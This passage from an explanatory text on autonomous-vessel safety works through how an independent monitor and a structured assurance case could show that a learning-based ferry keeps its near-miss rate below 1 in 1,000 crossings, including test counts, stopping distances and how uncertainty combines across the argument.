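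A monitor for the ferry could stop the engines and brake when radar shows a vessel too close ahead. It could not prevent a yacht from passing 10 metres from a stationary ferry, which counts as a near miss. The monitor can therefore support only a narrower claim, such as that the ferry itself will move to within 30 metres of another vessel on no more than 1 crossing in 1,000.

For that to happen, the learned components have to steer the ferry into danger and the monitor has to fail:

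rate of failures = rate of dangerous situations × monitor's failure rate in those situations

If dangerous situations occur on fewer than 1 crossing in 50 and the monitor fails in fewer than 1 in 20 of them, the monitor fails in a dangerous situation on fewer than 1 crossing in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, the operator would need 149 crossings without a dangerous situation and 59 successful tests of the monitor, instead of 2,995 clean crossings. The operator can test the monitor several times an hour by steering the ferry towards a floating dummy.

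This saving depends on the 59 tests resembling the dangerous situations that occur in service. Heavy rain might blind the camera and clutter the radar, so the monitor would fail in the same conditions as the detector. The operator has the same problem with two detectors that miss the same vessels. A monitor should therefore use its own sensor and computer, and the learned software should have no way to overrule it.

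The operator also has to show that the monitor acts early enough. Suppose the ferry moves at 5 metres a second, takes 2 seconds to start braking, and then slows by 0.25 metres a second every second. It needs 20 seconds of braking to stop. If the other vessel approaches at 3 metres a second, the monitor must act at this distance:

| Part of the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Gap that must remain | 30 |
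| Ferry's movement before braking starts | 10 |
| Ferry's movement while braking | 50 |
| Other vessel's approach over 22 seconds | 66 |
| Possible radar error | 5 |
| Total | 161 |

For a motorboat approaching at 10 metres a second, the total is 315 metres. In a busy harbour a vessel will often be that close, so a ferry with this monitor might hardly move. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by having the monitor predict where each vessel is going, but it would then start to resemble the learned predictor and be harder to verify.

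Testers can check a simple rule for every combination of inputs. With distance in whole metres up to 500 and speed in steps of 0.1 metres a second up to 8, there are only 40,581 combinations. But a correct rule will not help if the radar fails to pick up a low plastic kayak, so the sensor needs its own trials. Stopping also has to be safe wherever the monitor might stop the ferry, because a ferry that stops to avoid one danger could end up in the path of a container ship.

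If an update leaves the monitor unchanged, much of the evidence about the monitor still applies. The operator would mainly have to measure how often the new software creates dangerous situations, and check that these are not situations the monitor handles badly. Porter and colleagues suggest using a person as the monitor while no program is available, but only for tasks that a person can supervise effectively.

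### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Tate describes it as the means of showing that a system will do what it should, will not do what it shouldn't, and will work with people who use it correctly. Standards bodies including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have adopted assurance cases as their preferred approach. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella note in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) that results from every stage of a system's life can serve as evidence in an assurance case.

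The ferry's main claim might be that it will move to within 30 metres of another vessel on no more than 1 crossing in 1,000. Its assurance case could have four parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The learned components seldom create danger | Simulations, matched trials and supervised service | The trials had the same mixture of conditions as service |
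| The monitor stops the ferry in time | Complete check of the rule, trials with dummies | Radar works as well in service as in the trials |
| Other skippers behave as they did in the trials | Supervised service | Skippers do not change their habits |
| The evidence applies to the current software | Comparison of commands after each update | Small differences in commands do not matter |

Tate argues that each decision needs its own case, because approving a trial requires less evidence than approving passenger service. Different people also need different arguments. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers but was no use to a regulator.

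A harbour authority might want a single probability that the main claim is true. If each of the four parts has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is at least 80%, and about 81% if they are independent. For an argument with 20 such parts, the chance that all are right would be about 36% if they were independent, and could be as low as zero if they were not.

Even the 80% is doubtful, because it combines different kinds of input. A 95% confidence level from the zero-failure rule is not a 95% probability that the ferry is acceptable, and an engineer's 95% confidence that skippers will keep their habits is a judgement not based on a series of trials. The parts may also share an assumption. If the operator has misjudged how often fog occurs, both the simulations and the schedule of live trials may be wrong while agreeing with each other.

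The chance that the argument has left something out is harder still to estimate, and it can matter more than all the calculated errors. Suppose the authority is 95% sure that the argument is sound and the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but thinks the rate would be 1 in 50 if the argument were wrong. The average is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. About half of the expected failures then come from the 5% doubt, which more simulated crossings would not reduce.

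The authority can still approve the ferry without an overall probability for the argument, if the operator says in advance which observations would count against each part. For example, the case allows a dangerous situation on 1 crossing in 50, or about 10 in the first 500 crossings. At that rate, the chance of 20 or more would be only about 0.3%, so if 20 occurred, the authority could require a captain at the helm until the operator had found the cause.
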